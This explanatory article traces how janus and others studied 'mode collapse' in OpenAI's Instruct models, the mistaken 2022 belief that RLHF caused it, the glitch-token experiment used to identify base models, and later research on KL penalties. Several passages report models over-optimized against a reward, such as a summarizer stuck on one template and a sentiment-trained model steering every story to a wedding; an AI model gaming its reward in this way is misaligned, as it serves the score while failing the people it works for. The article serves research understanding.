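# How glitch tokens were used to trace the base models of OpenAI's Instruct models

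## What outsiders believed about OpenAI's Instruct models in 2022

In 2022 OpenAI sold access to its language models through an API, an interface that takes a piece of text from a customer's program and returns a continuation. Some of these were base models, which OpenAI had trained only to predict the next piece of text. Others were Instruct models, which were base models that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. OpenAI did not release the weights of either kind, and outsiders largely had to guess which base model each Instruct model came from and what the further training consisted of. In February 2023 a pseudonymous researcher known as janus used glitch tokens, rare entries in the models' vocabulary that GPT-3 models could not repeat, to investigate which base models OpenAI had used. Janus and many others had been wrong about the training method for months in 2022.

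### The models and the terms

A language model processes text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. OpenAI's API reported these probabilities as logprobs, their natural logarithms, so a logprob of -1.138 means a probability of about 32% and a logprob of 0 means certainty. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities and is calculated as −Σ p ln p, summed over the options. A model that gave every integer from 0 to 100 the same probability would have an entropy of about 4.6. If it gave one integer 70% and split the rest evenly among the others, the entropy would be about 2.0.

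To write text, a program draws a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before each draw. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower values shift probability toward the most likely tokens (at 0 the program always takes the top one), and higher values make the probabilities more even.

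Base models learn by predicting each next token in large amounts of text. OpenAI describes such models as "not trained with instruction following" on its page for *davinci-002*, which later replaced two of its early base models. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of objective on a smaller set of examples of the behavior the developer wants.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, goes further. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that most people had in mind. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on those demonstrations. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. OpenAI used those rankings to train a reward model, which gives a score r(x, y) to a completion y of a prompt x. For a pair in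 which a contractor preferred completion y₁ to completion y₂, the training loss is −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, so the difference between the scores represents the log odds that a contractor would prefer y₁. Finally, OpenAI used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to train the fine-tuned model to produce completions with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behavior.

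OpenAI's original GPT-3 base models were, from smallest to largest, ada, babbage, curie and davinci, which has 175 billion parameters. The first Instruct model on the API was davinci-instruct-beta. OpenAI then released text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001 and text-davinci-001, followed by text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. It also offered code-davinci-002, a code-completion model that turned out to be important in the lineage of the others. The names are easy to confuse, and they suggest relationships between the models that did not always exist.

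### What janus saw in text-davinci-002

In the autumn of 2022, janus worked at Conjecture, an AI alignment startup, and got GPT-3 to do interesting things as a hobby, according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022). On 8 November, janus published a long post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF." Now called *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the post described observations of text-davinci-002 and compared it with davinci. janus borrowed the term "mode collapse" from a well-known failure of image-generating networks and used it to mean drastic biases toward particular completions and patterns.

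One of the prompts was the question "Are bugs real?" At temperature 1, davinci continued it in many different ways, while the samples from text-davinci-002 were nearly identical, each explaining that the question has no one answer. On most tokens, text-davinci-002 gave its top choice a very high probability, often above 99%. For a similar prompt, once the model had produced a line break, it was more than 50% likely to continue with another line break and the words "There is no". The prompt "Are AIs real?" produced almost exactly the same template.

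In this example, text-davinci-002 had a few stock replies to the question rather than one. A reader who checked the probabilities for the bare question found that the model began with "Yes" about 38% of the time and with "There," the usual opening of the noncommittal answer, about 36% of the time. Another 12% went to "B," which always led to "Bugs are real," the reply this reader got at temperature 0. A second reader replicated the 36% figure and remarked that the post had left an impression closer to 90%. The entropy was still very low for an open-ended prompt, and 36% is a high probability for such a silly answer.

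janus's first explanation was unexciting. OpenAI's fine-tuning data probably contained many tactful answers to controversial questions, and a question about whether bugs are real looks enough like a controversial question to set off the same reply. What undermined this explanation was a piece of comic fiction. janus had asked text-davinci-002 for stories, in the style of an anonymous message board, told by the attorney hired for LaMDA, the Google chatbot that the engineer Blake Lemoine had put in touch with a lawyer. Again and again the narrator left just as the story was getting started. Resampling from a slightly later point gave essentially the same endings. It is hard to believe that OpenAI's training data held many stories of this sort that fizzled out on cue, so the narrowing seemed to have spread well beyond the examples that first produced it.

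The models davinci and text-davinci-002 also differed when prompted for a random number. Conjecture's copy of *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) gives a prompt for a random integer between 0 and 100 that breaks off after the words "Ok, the integer is." The probabilities from davinci were fairly uniform, with a slight bump at 42, while text-davinci-002 gave 97 the highest probability by a wide margin. Ian McKenzie, who ran some of these experiments, plotted the probabilities of all the numbers for both models, and text-davinci-002's ranking looked unrelated to davinci's.

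People are bad at inventing random numbers, so a model that imitates them accurately might be biased too. janus therefore tried prompts in which the answerer only reports the roll of a fair die. text-davinci-002 was still biased, and it favored the highest number on the die. Over a range of other prompts, its top choice was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between about 10% and 70%. Small changes in wording seldom changed the top choice, but a completely different prompt often did. One prompt, a transcript of a Python interpreter calling a random number function, produced a fairly flat distribution, flatter than davinci's. Most of this effect disappeared when janus put the same code inside a chat. So OpenAI's training had not removed the model's ability to spread its probabilities, but whether the model showed that ability depended on the format of the prompt.

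### Why a lower temperature did not seem to explain it

Several people told janus that all this sounded like the effect of a lower temperature. The suggestion is reasonable and testable. If fine-tuning had only sharpened the base model's distribution, as sampling at temperature 0.5 would, then sampling at temperature 2 would restore the original distribution exactly. The ranking of tokens would also be unchanged, because raising every probability to the same power keeps them in order.

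janus tested the first prediction. At temperature 1.4 the answers about bugs hardly changed. At 1.9 they quickly fell apart into word salad, yet up to the point where a nonsensical token derailed them they kept close to the old template. The trouble is that a higher temperature lifts every unlikely token at once, and a vocabulary holds tens of thousands of those. Together they swamp the text before the sensible alternatives, whose probabilities had shrunk to almost nothing, get much of a chance.

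The random numbers test the prediction about ranking. Changing the temperature can't turn a slight preference for 42 into a strong preference for 97. This seems the better of the two arguments because it doesn't require judging whether sampled text looks normal. However, text-davinci-002 also had 42 as its top choice quite often.

The model's behavior over many tokens persuaded janus most. In one test, janus took a temperature-0 answer to a variant of the bugs question, changed a word near the start and let the model continue from there. The model worked the change into a grammatical sentence and then reached almost the same ending, to the effect that each individual must decide. janus next inserted a much stranger clause, about people who mistake "mere shadows" for substance, and the final sentence was still word for word the same. The text diverged only after several more edits, and even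 then the model's confidence in each token stayed high. janus called such endpoints attractors, by analogy with dynamical systems, and had found nothing like them in the base model even at low temperatures.

One reader doubted that anything so unusual was going on. The reader argued that OpenAI built text-davinci-002 to do what a user asks, and that a model that gives a claim an 80% probability should reply "Probably" every time, instead of "Yes" in four samples out of five. On this view, fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to stick with the answer it would have given at temperature 0, and this behavior carries over to other prompts. This explains the bugs fairly well, and perhaps the stories. It explains the number 97 less well, because 97 was not the base model's top answer at any temperature. The reader granted that the training had done something a little more sophisticated than making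 likely answers likelier.

### Why almost everyone assumed RLHF

janus and others assumed that RLHF was involved, though nothing in these observations required it. OpenAI's wording made this an easy assumption. In the abstract of their paper, Ouyang and colleagues describe fine-tuning GPT-3 on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning, and write, "We call the resulting models InstructGPT." In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that "these InstructGPT models" were now the default on the API and named RLHF as the "core technique" behind them. Anyone who read both would conclude that the Instruct models on the API were the RLHF models from the paper.

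However, OpenAI explained in a footnote to the announcement that the InstructGPT models on the API were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method." The company promised to describe that method in an upcoming publication. janus came across the footnote only in November, on the day of the correction.

Theory also seemed to suggest that RLHF was responsible. A base model's training objective rewards calibration. If a word follows in 30% of cases, the model does best by giving it a 30% probability. Reinforcement learning doesn't reward variety in this way. A model's expected reward is the average of its completions' scores, weighted by their probabilities, so it is highest when all the probability is on whatever scores highest. The reward model scores one completion at a time, so it can't favor a model whose answers vary between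 samples. The penalty for drifting from the starting model weakens this tendency but does not remove it. A model that put most of its probability on 97, for no apparent reason, looked like the product of this kind of training. janus later wrote that the odd behaviors had added to the confidence that RLHF was responsible, and that the attractors in particular had suggested training on the outcomes of whole completions.

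This was a sound reason to expect models trained with RLHF to have low entropy, but much weaker evidence that any given low-entropy model had been trained that way, because other methods might have the same effect and nobody had checked whether they did.

For months, janus had talked to dozens of people about the strange things text-davinci-002 did "due to RLHF." The post's acknowledgments thank people at Conjecture, Anthropic and OpenAI for useful discussions. None of them objected, and janus may have taken this as confirmation from people who would know. The mistaken belief that text-davinci-002 was trained with RLHF was widespread by then, and janus could point to another LessWrong post, an article and many tweets that repeated it. A LessWrong moderator picked out janus's post for the site's readers partly because it seemed to show how RLHF changes language models. The moderator later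 added that this had turned out not to be true of RLHF, and that they probably would not have picked the post had they known.

### The correction and the model index

On 19 November 2022, janus published a correction as a separate post and at the top of the original post. janus wrote that "multiple credible sources" had provided evidence that text-davinci-002 "was not trained with RLHF." janus removed "due to RLHF" from the original title but left the body unchanged, asking readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever it named RLHF as the model's training method. janus argued that the observations held up on their own, but apologized for contributing to a "misinformation cascade" by treating an attractive hypothesis as fact on the basis of partial information.

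janus did not give up the idea that RLHF causes mode collapse as well. The correction cites two models that OpenAI had over-optimized, meaning that training had pushed their reward scores so high that the scores no longer tracked what people wanted. One came from OpenAI's earlier work on summarizing posts from the forum Reddit. It wrote every summary to the same peculiar template, down to misspellings such as "postponees." The other reached janus as an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. A team there had accidentally over-optimized a model against a reward for positive sentiment, and whatever the prompt, the text ended up at a wedding party. In most cases the story found its way there plausibly. At least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

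OpenAI had published samples from the summarizing model, but the wedding story is secondhand, and the team had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset. Both cases show that reinforcement learning can destroy variety when developers push it much too far, but not what it does at the strength used in a product.

Shortly after the correction, OpenAI published a page called "Model index for researchers," which answered much of what outsiders had been guessing about. OpenAI has since removed the page, but LessWrong readers copied its main entries at the time, and later papers restated them. According to the index, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with a method called FeedME. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) expands the name as "Feedback Made Easy" and defines it as supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people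 and on model outputs that labelers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. The index listed RLHF for text-davinci-003, using PPO with a reward model trained on human comparisons. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models for Instruction Controllable Summarization* (2023) repeats both entries in an appendix.

The index also used the name InstructGPT for models trained in three different ways, only one of which was RLHF. The entry on davinci-instruct-beta below comes from a Chinese-language copy of the index's table on the site cfanz.cn. That copy also includes OpenAI's remark that the FeedME models were trained on the best completions from all its models, so the highly rated outputs did not necessarily come from the base model that OpenAI was fine-tuning.

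| Instruct model | Training method in the index | Model it was built on |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | Supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations | Not listed |
| text-ada-001 | No entry | Not listed |
| text-babbage-001, text-curie-001 | FeedME | Not listed |
| text-davinci-001 | FeedME | davinci, according to Ye and colleagues |
| text-davinci-002 | FeedME | code-davinci-002 |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF (PPO) | An improvement on text-davinci-002 |

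The entry for text-davinci-002 also gave its base model as code-davinci-002, which OpenAI now placed at the root of a series called GPT-3.5. The public had not heard of GPT-3.5 before, and most users had taken text-davinci-002 for a version of GPT-3. OpenAI did not explain how code-davinci-002 differed from davinci, so Ye and colleagues joined the two series with a dashed line in the family tree they drew from the documentation.

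janus had already suspected as much. A footnote to the November post reads "I'm pretty sure davinci is not actually the base for text-davinci-002," and proposes code-davinci-002 as the likelier candidate. The footnote still blames RLHF for the change in random numbers, so it almost certainly predates the correction. It also repairs a weakness in the post, which had used davinci as the point of comparison throughout. According to janus, code-davinci-002 gave random numbers very similar to davinci's, and its ranking too looked unrelated to the one from text-davinci-002. The argument about 97 therefore survives the change of base model.

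By the end of 2022, an outsider could look up how OpenAI had trained most of its Instruct models, and could name the base model of text-davinci-002. The table gave no base model for davinci-instruct-beta or the smaller text-…-001 models. Their names suggested that they were based on the original GPT-3 models, but the names were not reliable evidence, because text-davinci-002 was not based on davinci, as its name had suggested.

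## The February 2023 experiment and what its numbers show

In February 2023, janus tried to identify the base models missing from OpenAI's index by asking the models to repeat a string they could not repeat.

### Glitch tokens and where they come from

The string was " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space. It is a single token in the 50,257-token vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share. When people asked ChatGPT to repeat it in January 2023, the answer was "distribute".

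Developers fix a model's vocabulary before they train the model. A tokenizer starts from single bytes, finds the pair of neighboring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges them into a new piece, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. Common words get their own tokens this way, and so does any odd string that appears often enough. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces many of these odd strings to their sources. SolidGoldMagikarp was a Reddit user. Several other tokens are the names of frequent posters on r/counting, a forum whose members post ever-larger whole numbers, and more come from the back ends of online shops and the log files of computer games. The vocabulary also contains "GoldMagikarp," which the tokenizer presumably built on the way to the full name.

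OpenAI then trained its models on more carefully selected text. If that text left out the forum pages and log files, the model would hardly ever have seen some of its tokens in use. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up when the token appears and that training adjusts. Training barely adjusts the embedding of a token that never appears, so the model learns nothing useful about it. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) also attribute glitch tokens to the disconnect between making the tokenizer and training the model, and note that people have found them in a variety of models.

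Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found these tokens by accident, as they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023). They were working at SERI-MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, and were sorting the tokens of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary, into clusters with similar embeddings. To see what a cluster had in common, they looked up the token nearest to its centroid, the average of its embeddings. The same few strange strings kept coming up, and usually they didn't belong to the cluster. These strings turned out to be the tokens nearest to the centroid of the whole vocabulary. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is about 0.06 from that point, while the average token is about 1.0 away.

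Rumbelow and Watkins then asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat every token in the vocabulary, and it repeated most of them. After further checks with ChatGPT, they considered 133 tokens truly weird. When asked to repeat one of these, davinci-instruct-beta might reply that it had not heard, spell out a different word or insult the user.

A follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), compared glitch tokens with ordinary strings. It gave GPT-J three examples of a string followed by its copy, then a new string to copy. GPT-J copied only 17 of 85 glitch tokens, but all 100 English words and all 100 nonsense strings. The failures were therefore specific to these tokens, not common to unfamiliar strings. Closeness to the centroid doesn't define glitch tokens, however, because in GPT2-xl, a larger version of GPT-2, they tended to be as far from it as possible.

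### How janus compared the models

The glitch tokens interested janus because different models might mishandle them in different ways. If an untrained embedding stays close to its random starting values, models that share those values should make similar mistakes, and an Instruct model should inherit its base model's mistakes.

janus began by reading what the models wrote. A tweet of 2 February 2023, evidently by janus, already reported the main finding. Asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", code-davinci-002 frequently produced either "distribute" or "disperse." ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably produced "distribute," and text-davinci-002 reliably produced "disperse." Instruct models outside the GPT-3.5 series behaved quite differently.

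This approach failed for the smaller models. The smaller Instruct models, such as text-curie-001, gave consistent odd answers, but the text from the small base models varied so much that janus could not tell by eye whether they were more likely than usual to produce the same answers. A base model might give a word ten times its normal probability and still produce it only once in several hundred samples. Lowering the temperature didn't help.

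The probabilities were more informative. janus gave an Instruct model a prompt containing the glitch token and looked for a next token that the model strongly favored. janus then gave the same prompt to five base models (ada, babbage, curie, davinci and code-davinci-002) and noted the probability each gave to that next token. If one base model gave it an unusually high probability, janus took that model to be the Instruct model's base.

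The prompt for text-curie-001 was "Please can you repeat back the string ' SolidGoldMagikarp' to me?", followed by the start of an answer, `The string "`. The model gave "Go" a probability of 11.9% as the next token, and curie gave it 2.8%. None of the other base models gave it more than 0.0072%.

The table gives the results for all seven Instruct models. The last column is the highest base-model probability divided by the second highest, which equals e raised to the difference between their logprobs. For "dis," the logprobs were −1.138 and −7.890, so the ratio is e^6.752, or about 860.

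| Instruct model | Added after the question | Token it favored | Highest base model | Runner-up | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | Nothing | "Re" (24.4%) | ada (0.296%) | davinci (0.204%) | 1.5 |
| text-babbage-001 | Nothing | "An" (65.2%) | babbage (0.461%) | code-davinci-002 (0.186%) | 2.5 |
| text-curie-001 | `The string "` | "Go" (11.9%) | curie (2.79%) | code-davinci-002 (0.0072%) | 390 |
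| text-davinci-001 | `The string "` | "inc" (67.2%) | babbage (0.0160%) | code-davinci-002 (0.0065%) | 2.5 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | Nothing | "e" (22.8%) | babbage (0.072%) | davinci (0.057%) | 1.3 |
| text-davinci-002 | `The word is '` | "dis" (99.99%) | code-davinci-002 (32.0%) | davinci (0.037%) | 860 |
| text-davinci-003 | `The word is '` | "dist" (99.84%) | code-davinci-002 (32.7%) | ada (0.057%) | 580 |

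janus named a base model for every Instruct model except text-davinci-001 and davinci-instruct-beta.

### The clear matches

Three of the ratios are in the hundreds, which is hard to attribute to chance. The base models of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were already publicly known, as janus noted below the results, so these two correct matches are useful mainly as a check on the method.

The match between text-curie-001 and curie is the best new evidence in the experiment. OpenAI had never documented that link, though anyone would have guessed it from the name. The name text-davinci-002 had misled people, so evidence that didn't depend on names was worth having.

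### "Disperse" and "distribute"

janus also found something that OpenAI had not documented at all. The token "dis" is the beginning of "disperse," and "dist" is the beginning of "distribute." code-davinci-002 gave each of them about 32%, so it put nearly two-thirds of its probability on two words that have no obvious connection to the string. text-davinci-002 gave "dis" 99.99% and "dist" about four in a billion. text-davinci-003 gave "dist" 99.84% and "dis" 0.15%. Each Instruct model had kept one of its base model's two wrong answers and almost entirely dropped the other.

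A lower temperature could not have caused this change in both models. code-davinci-002 slightly preferred "dist," so sharpening its probabilities would always favor "dist," but text-davinci-002 shifted away from it.

The split also makes it more likely that OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 from code-davinci-002 than from text-davinci-002. Training from code-davinci-002 only had to tip an even balance toward "distribute," while training from text-davinci-002 would have had to reverse a preference of more than 200 million to one. OpenAI is unlikely to have trained either model on this string deliberately. Reinforcement learning would not have reversed the preference directly either, because it reinforces completions that the model actually produces, and text-davinci-002 would practically never have produced "distribute" here.

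This is suggestive but falls well short of proof. As janus pointed out, text-davinci-002 often gave extremely low probabilities to everything except its top choice, so the tiny figure for "dist" need not mean that the model disfavored "dist" in particular. Training on other prompts can also change a model's response to this one, especially when the response depends on an embedding that training has barely updated. If anything, OpenAI's own descriptions point the other way. Karhade's *OpenAI Released GPT-3 Text-davinci-003. I Compared It With 002* reproduces the company's announcement that text-davinci-003 "builds on top of our previous InstructGPT models." That could mean OpenAI continued training the same weights, or only that the new product followed the old ones.

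One reader wondered whether text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 would look more alike if someone compared their rankings of all the tokens, since rankings are less affected by extreme confidence. The reply was a guess that the correlation would be positive, with a promise to check. A positive correlation alone would not show that one model was trained from the other, because two models trained separately from code-davinci-002 should also have similar rankings. It would be more useful to check whether text-davinci-003's rankings were closer to those of text-davinci-002 than to those of code-davinci-002.

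### The weak matches

The evidence for text-ada-001 and text-babbage-001 is much weaker. For text-ada-001, ada gave "Re" about 1.5 times the probability that davinci did. But the four base models other than ada differed from each other on this token by a factor of up to 2.3, and nobody thinks they were all related to text-ada-001, so a factor of 1.5 is well within that variation. For text-babbage-001, babbage led by a factor of 2.5, while the remaining base models differed by a factor of up to 2.1. This is slightly stronger evidence, but it is still a single measurement.

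babbage also came first for text-davinci-001, by the same factor of 2.5 that janus accepted as a match for text-babbage-001. Yet janus reported no match, and nobody believes that OpenAI built text-davinci-001 on babbage. A commenter argued that the ada result should not count as a solid success, because the link between ada and text-ada-001 was weaker than the one between babbage and text-davinci-001.

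In janus's defense, the two leads of 2.5 are not quite equivalent. On the token that text-davinci-001 favored, the base models other than babbage differed by a factor of up to 84, so a lead of 2.5 there means very little. But janus gave no threshold or rule for taking this variation into account, so a reader of the post can't tell how large a lead must be to count.

The order of the base models adds some evidence, because which one should come first was already expected from the models' names. Apart from text-curie-001, there were four older Instruct models, and the expected base model came first for two of them. If each of the five base models were equally likely to come first, at least two of the four would match by chance about 18% of the time. OpenAI probably trained text-ada-001 from ada and text-babbage-001 from babbage, but the main reason to think so is still their names.

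### The two models without a match

Davinci was the obvious candidate for the base model of both text-davinci-001 and davinci-instruct-beta. It ranked third for text-davinci-001 and second for davinci-instruct-beta, with probabilities far too low to suggest a connection. The failure with text-davinci-001 is more interesting because the test used the same kind of prompt that worked so well for text-curie-001, and because Ye and colleagues later listed davinci as the base of text-davinci-001.

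If they are right, the method missed a real link, and janus's numbers fit two possible explanations. Fine-tuning may have changed the model's response to the glitch token too much for the original pattern to remain visible, or OpenAI may have started from a different version of davinci than the one it offered on the API.

A different test, published later the same month, also failed to connect these models. *Fingerprinting LLMs with unconditioned distribution* (2023) describes prompting OpenAI's models with only the marker that signals the start of a new document. At temperatures above 0, davinci tended to write movie reviews and lists of characters, text-davinci-001 wrote news agency copy, and davinci-instruct-beta repeatedly wrote about a high school in Los Angeles. At temperature 0, text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and code-davinci-002 all wrote almost the same Java file.

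code-cushman-001, another of OpenAI's code models, did the same, although the post's author presumed it had a different base model. The author therefore suspected that the shared file reflected similar training data or fine-tuning rather than a common base. The same caution applies to janus's method, although the two tests measure different things. janus compared only five base models, and code-cushman-001 was not among them. code-davinci-002's large lead shows that it was by far the closest of the five, but a model outside the five might have come just as close. The documentation rules this out for text-davinci-002, but nothing would rule it out for a model without documentation.

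### What the design left out

janus published results for only one glitch token, and wrote that others had given similar results. Since each Instruct model got a single test, the post gives no idea how much the ratios would vary from one token to the next. A second token could easily have put davinci ahead of ada for text-ada-001, or turned up a clear match for text-davinci-001.

The prompts also differed between models, which may have affected the results. When the prompt ends in an open quotation mark, the model's next token has to begin its version of the string. All three clear matches came from prompts like this. After the bare question, a base model can continue with almost anything, including another question or a line of narration, so the probability of "Re" may have little to do with the glitch token. janus observed that larger base models seemed to be more strongly correlated with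 their Instruct models. The ratios for ada, babbage, curie and code-davinci-002 rise in that order, but janus used the bare question for the two smallest and an open quotation mark for the two largest, so the prompt could account for much of the increase.

The experiment also had no control with an ordinary word. If ada had still given "Re" a higher probability than the other base models did when asked to repeat "turntable," the result would reflect a general tendency in ada, not an effect of the glitch token. That tendency might still be evidence of lineage if text-ada-001 had inherited it, but untrained embeddings would no longer explain the result. This worry is slight for "disperse" and "distribute," since there is little reason to expect a model to answer with either word when asked to repeat an ordinary one.

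janus also picked the prompts and favored tokens by looking for strong effects, without reporting how many combinations had failed. This doesn't guarantee a match, because the choice depended on the Instruct model and the comparison was between base models. But it leaves room for luck when the ratios are small.

Another commenter praised the work and urged caution about fingerprinting methods that rely only on a model's outputs. The commenter wanted someone to test such methods on models whose origins can be checked, and measure how often they find a link that does not exist and how often they miss one that does. Ideally, the commenter wanted the tests to include attempts to fool the method. janus's experiment included only two Instruct models with a documented base, and both had the same base, which is far too few to estimate either rate.

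### The withdrawal of the models

The public can no longer repeat the experiment. Rumbelow and Watkins noted on 14 February 2023 that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for the API models ada, babbage, curie, davinci and all six text- models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, which announced the shutdown plan in July 2023, also lists davinci-instruct-beta.

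The page lists code-davinci-002 twice, with shutdown dates of 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024. Some access must have continued after the earlier date, because OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) reports a 15-minute interruption to the model on 2 June 2023. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, customers who had already set up text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 or code-davinci-002 on Microsoft's cloud could keep using them until 5 July 2024.

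OpenAI redirected the old base model names to new models, so a request for davinci after the shutdown would go to davinci-002. Anyone who reran janus's comparison without noticing this would have been testing a different model. OpenAI later scheduled the replacements for shutdown too, on 28 September 2026. Unless OpenAI releases the weights, only it can run the missing controls on the models janus compared.

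## What the lineage meant for the claim that RLHF causes mode collapse

To show that a training method changed a model, a researcher has to compare the trained model with its own base model and know which method the developer used. The 2022 case against RLHF met neither condition. janus compared text-davinci-002 mainly with davinci, but OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 from code-davinci-002, using FeedME rather than RLHF. Any difference between davinci and text-davinci-002 could therefore come from the fine-tuning, from differences between the two base models, or from both.

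The glitch-token experiment can only help identify the base model. A preference for "disperse" or "distribute" could survive either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so it can't show which one OpenAI used. And OpenAI had already named the base model for text-davinci-002.

The experiment matters more for text-davinci-003, the RLHF model. If OpenAI trained it from code-davinci-002, as the split between the two words weakly suggests, comparing those two models shows the combined effect of all the further training. If OpenAI trained it from text-davinci-002 instead, FeedME had already narrowed the model before RLHF began, and the effect of RLHF alone is the difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

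### The March 2023 comparison

In March 2023, researchers at Conjecture, where janus had done the original work, published *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. By then OpenAI had released text-davinci-003, so the researchers could compare a base model, a FeedME model and an RLHF model. They defined mode collapse as a large increase in a model's confidence and a drop in the entropy of its outputs.

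They used two of janus's prompts, a bare request for a random integer between 0 and 100 and a chat in which a user asks an AI assistant for one. They also wrote a request for a number "uniformly at random" and two prompts that don't resemble requests, a Python session and a command line that each print a random number. The API did not report the probability of every token, so the error bars on their entropy figures show how high the entropy could be if the model had spread the remaining probability evenly over everything except the numbers.

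text-davinci-002 collapsed on both of janus's prompts, but text-davinci-003 did not collapse to 97 on the bare request. Across janus's two prompts and the two computer prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the others. On the "uniformly at random" prompt, the base model even had the lowest entropy of the three.

That base model was davinci. The researchers had repeated janus's mistake, months after OpenAI's index had named code-davinci-002. After a commenter pointed this out, they reran the comparison with code-davinci-002 and made it the main focus of the post. They wrote that little changed, except that code-davinci-002 never had "starkly the lowest entropy," whereas davinci had. So the most surprising result had depended on the wrong baseline. They also noted that the "uniformly at random" result was weaker than they had hoped because text-davinci-002 did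 not seem to answer that prompt with a number.

In one check, the researchers still used davinci, giving it the start of janus's story about LaMDA's attorney at temperature 0.3. In six of ten completions somebody left, as in janus's samples, and in three the text got stuck repeating itself. This suggests that the prompt itself makes that ending likely, even in a model without instruction training, so the story is weaker evidence of collapse than it had seemed. The check can't measure what FeedME changed, and the low temperature probably exaggerated the effect.

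The comparison used five prompts and one predicted token per prompt, which is enough to show that RLHF does not always produce the collapse janus had found, but too little to rank the two training methods. After OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report showed that RLHF had made GPT-4 less calibrated, the researchers added a concession that this was a case of RLHF lowering entropy. They maintained only that they knew of no strong argument for why RLHF should cause more collapse than fine-tuning does.

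### Whether the KL penalty protects variety

The researchers did have an argument for why RLHF might cause less. RLHF usually includes a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model π has moved from a reference model π₀:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

Training then maximizes the average reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the divergence is small, the two models give similar probabilities to everything, so their entropies are similar too. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, so it could move a model further from its base. The researchers sketched a bound on the difference in entropy, but warned that its constants might be too large for the bound to be useful in practice.

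The weakness of the argument is that a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, so the penalty sets no fixed limit on divergence. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard result that the best possible model under this objective gives each completion a probability proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β). Suppose two completions are equally likely at first and their rewards differ by 0.01. The better one ends up about 1.1 times as likely as the other if β is 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely if β is 0.001. When the penalty is weak, a training run that works perfectly will therefore remove most of the variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximizing average reward, and treats the KL penalty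 as a counterweight that developers must tune carefully.

The effect of the KL penalty also depends on which model serves as the reference. Ouyang and colleagues used the supervised model, not the base model. If supervised training had already removed much of the variety in the outputs, the penalty would help keep that variety from returning.

In the comments, the post's author said that Anthropic had found the KL penalty possibly "wholly irrelevant" in its RLHF work, and took this as a sign that RLHF needs no special measures against collapse. But if the penalty does so little, it can't explain why text-davinci-003 kept its entropy. The writer Gwern replied that OpenAI had mixed some of the original training text into RLHF, which would have a similar effect to a KL penalty.

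### Sameness that entropy can miss

Gwern did not believe the main result either, and wrote that anyone who generated more than a few poems noticed how narrow text-davinci-003 was. Gwern spent a few hours writing Japanese waka verse and got no usable poem from text-davinci-003, because they all read like greeting cards. By contrast, text-davinci-002 easily varied its topics and even switched forms. Gwern considered text-davinci-002 collapsed as well, but much easier to prompt out of its usual patterns. Gwern ranked davinci as the most varied of the three and text-davinci-003 as the least, but admitted that davinci might not be a fair comparison.

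These are one person's impressions, without counts or a fixed set of prompts. But Gwern also suggested why the entropy figures might not reflect what users saw. A chess grandmaster facing a mediocre player may have many equally good moves that all lead to victory. Similarly, a model can have many options for each word and still end every story at a wedding, as in Christiano's anecdote.

Even the entropy of whole texts would not necessarily reveal this. Suppose one model always ends its story at a wedding but has 1,000 equally likely ways to tell it. Another has ten equally likely endings, with 100 equally likely tellings of each. Both have an entropy of ln 1000, or about 6.9, but most readers would find the second model far more varied. The Conjecture comparison measured only the choice of a number, so it could not have detected a difference like this.

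Gwern suggested comparing the meanings of whole samples using embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers. The post's author had tried this with OpenAI's embedding model but given up because it seemed to place similar completions far apart.

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) later compared 4,374 stories from davinci-instruct-beta, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, a later chat model. The prompts specified narrators of different ethnicities, genders, sexual orientations and levels of education, and a program grouped the stories by topic. The stories from gpt-3.5-turbo repeated the same themes and names, such as Amara and Rachel, whatever narrator the prompt specified. For most stories from the other two models, the program found no coherent topic.

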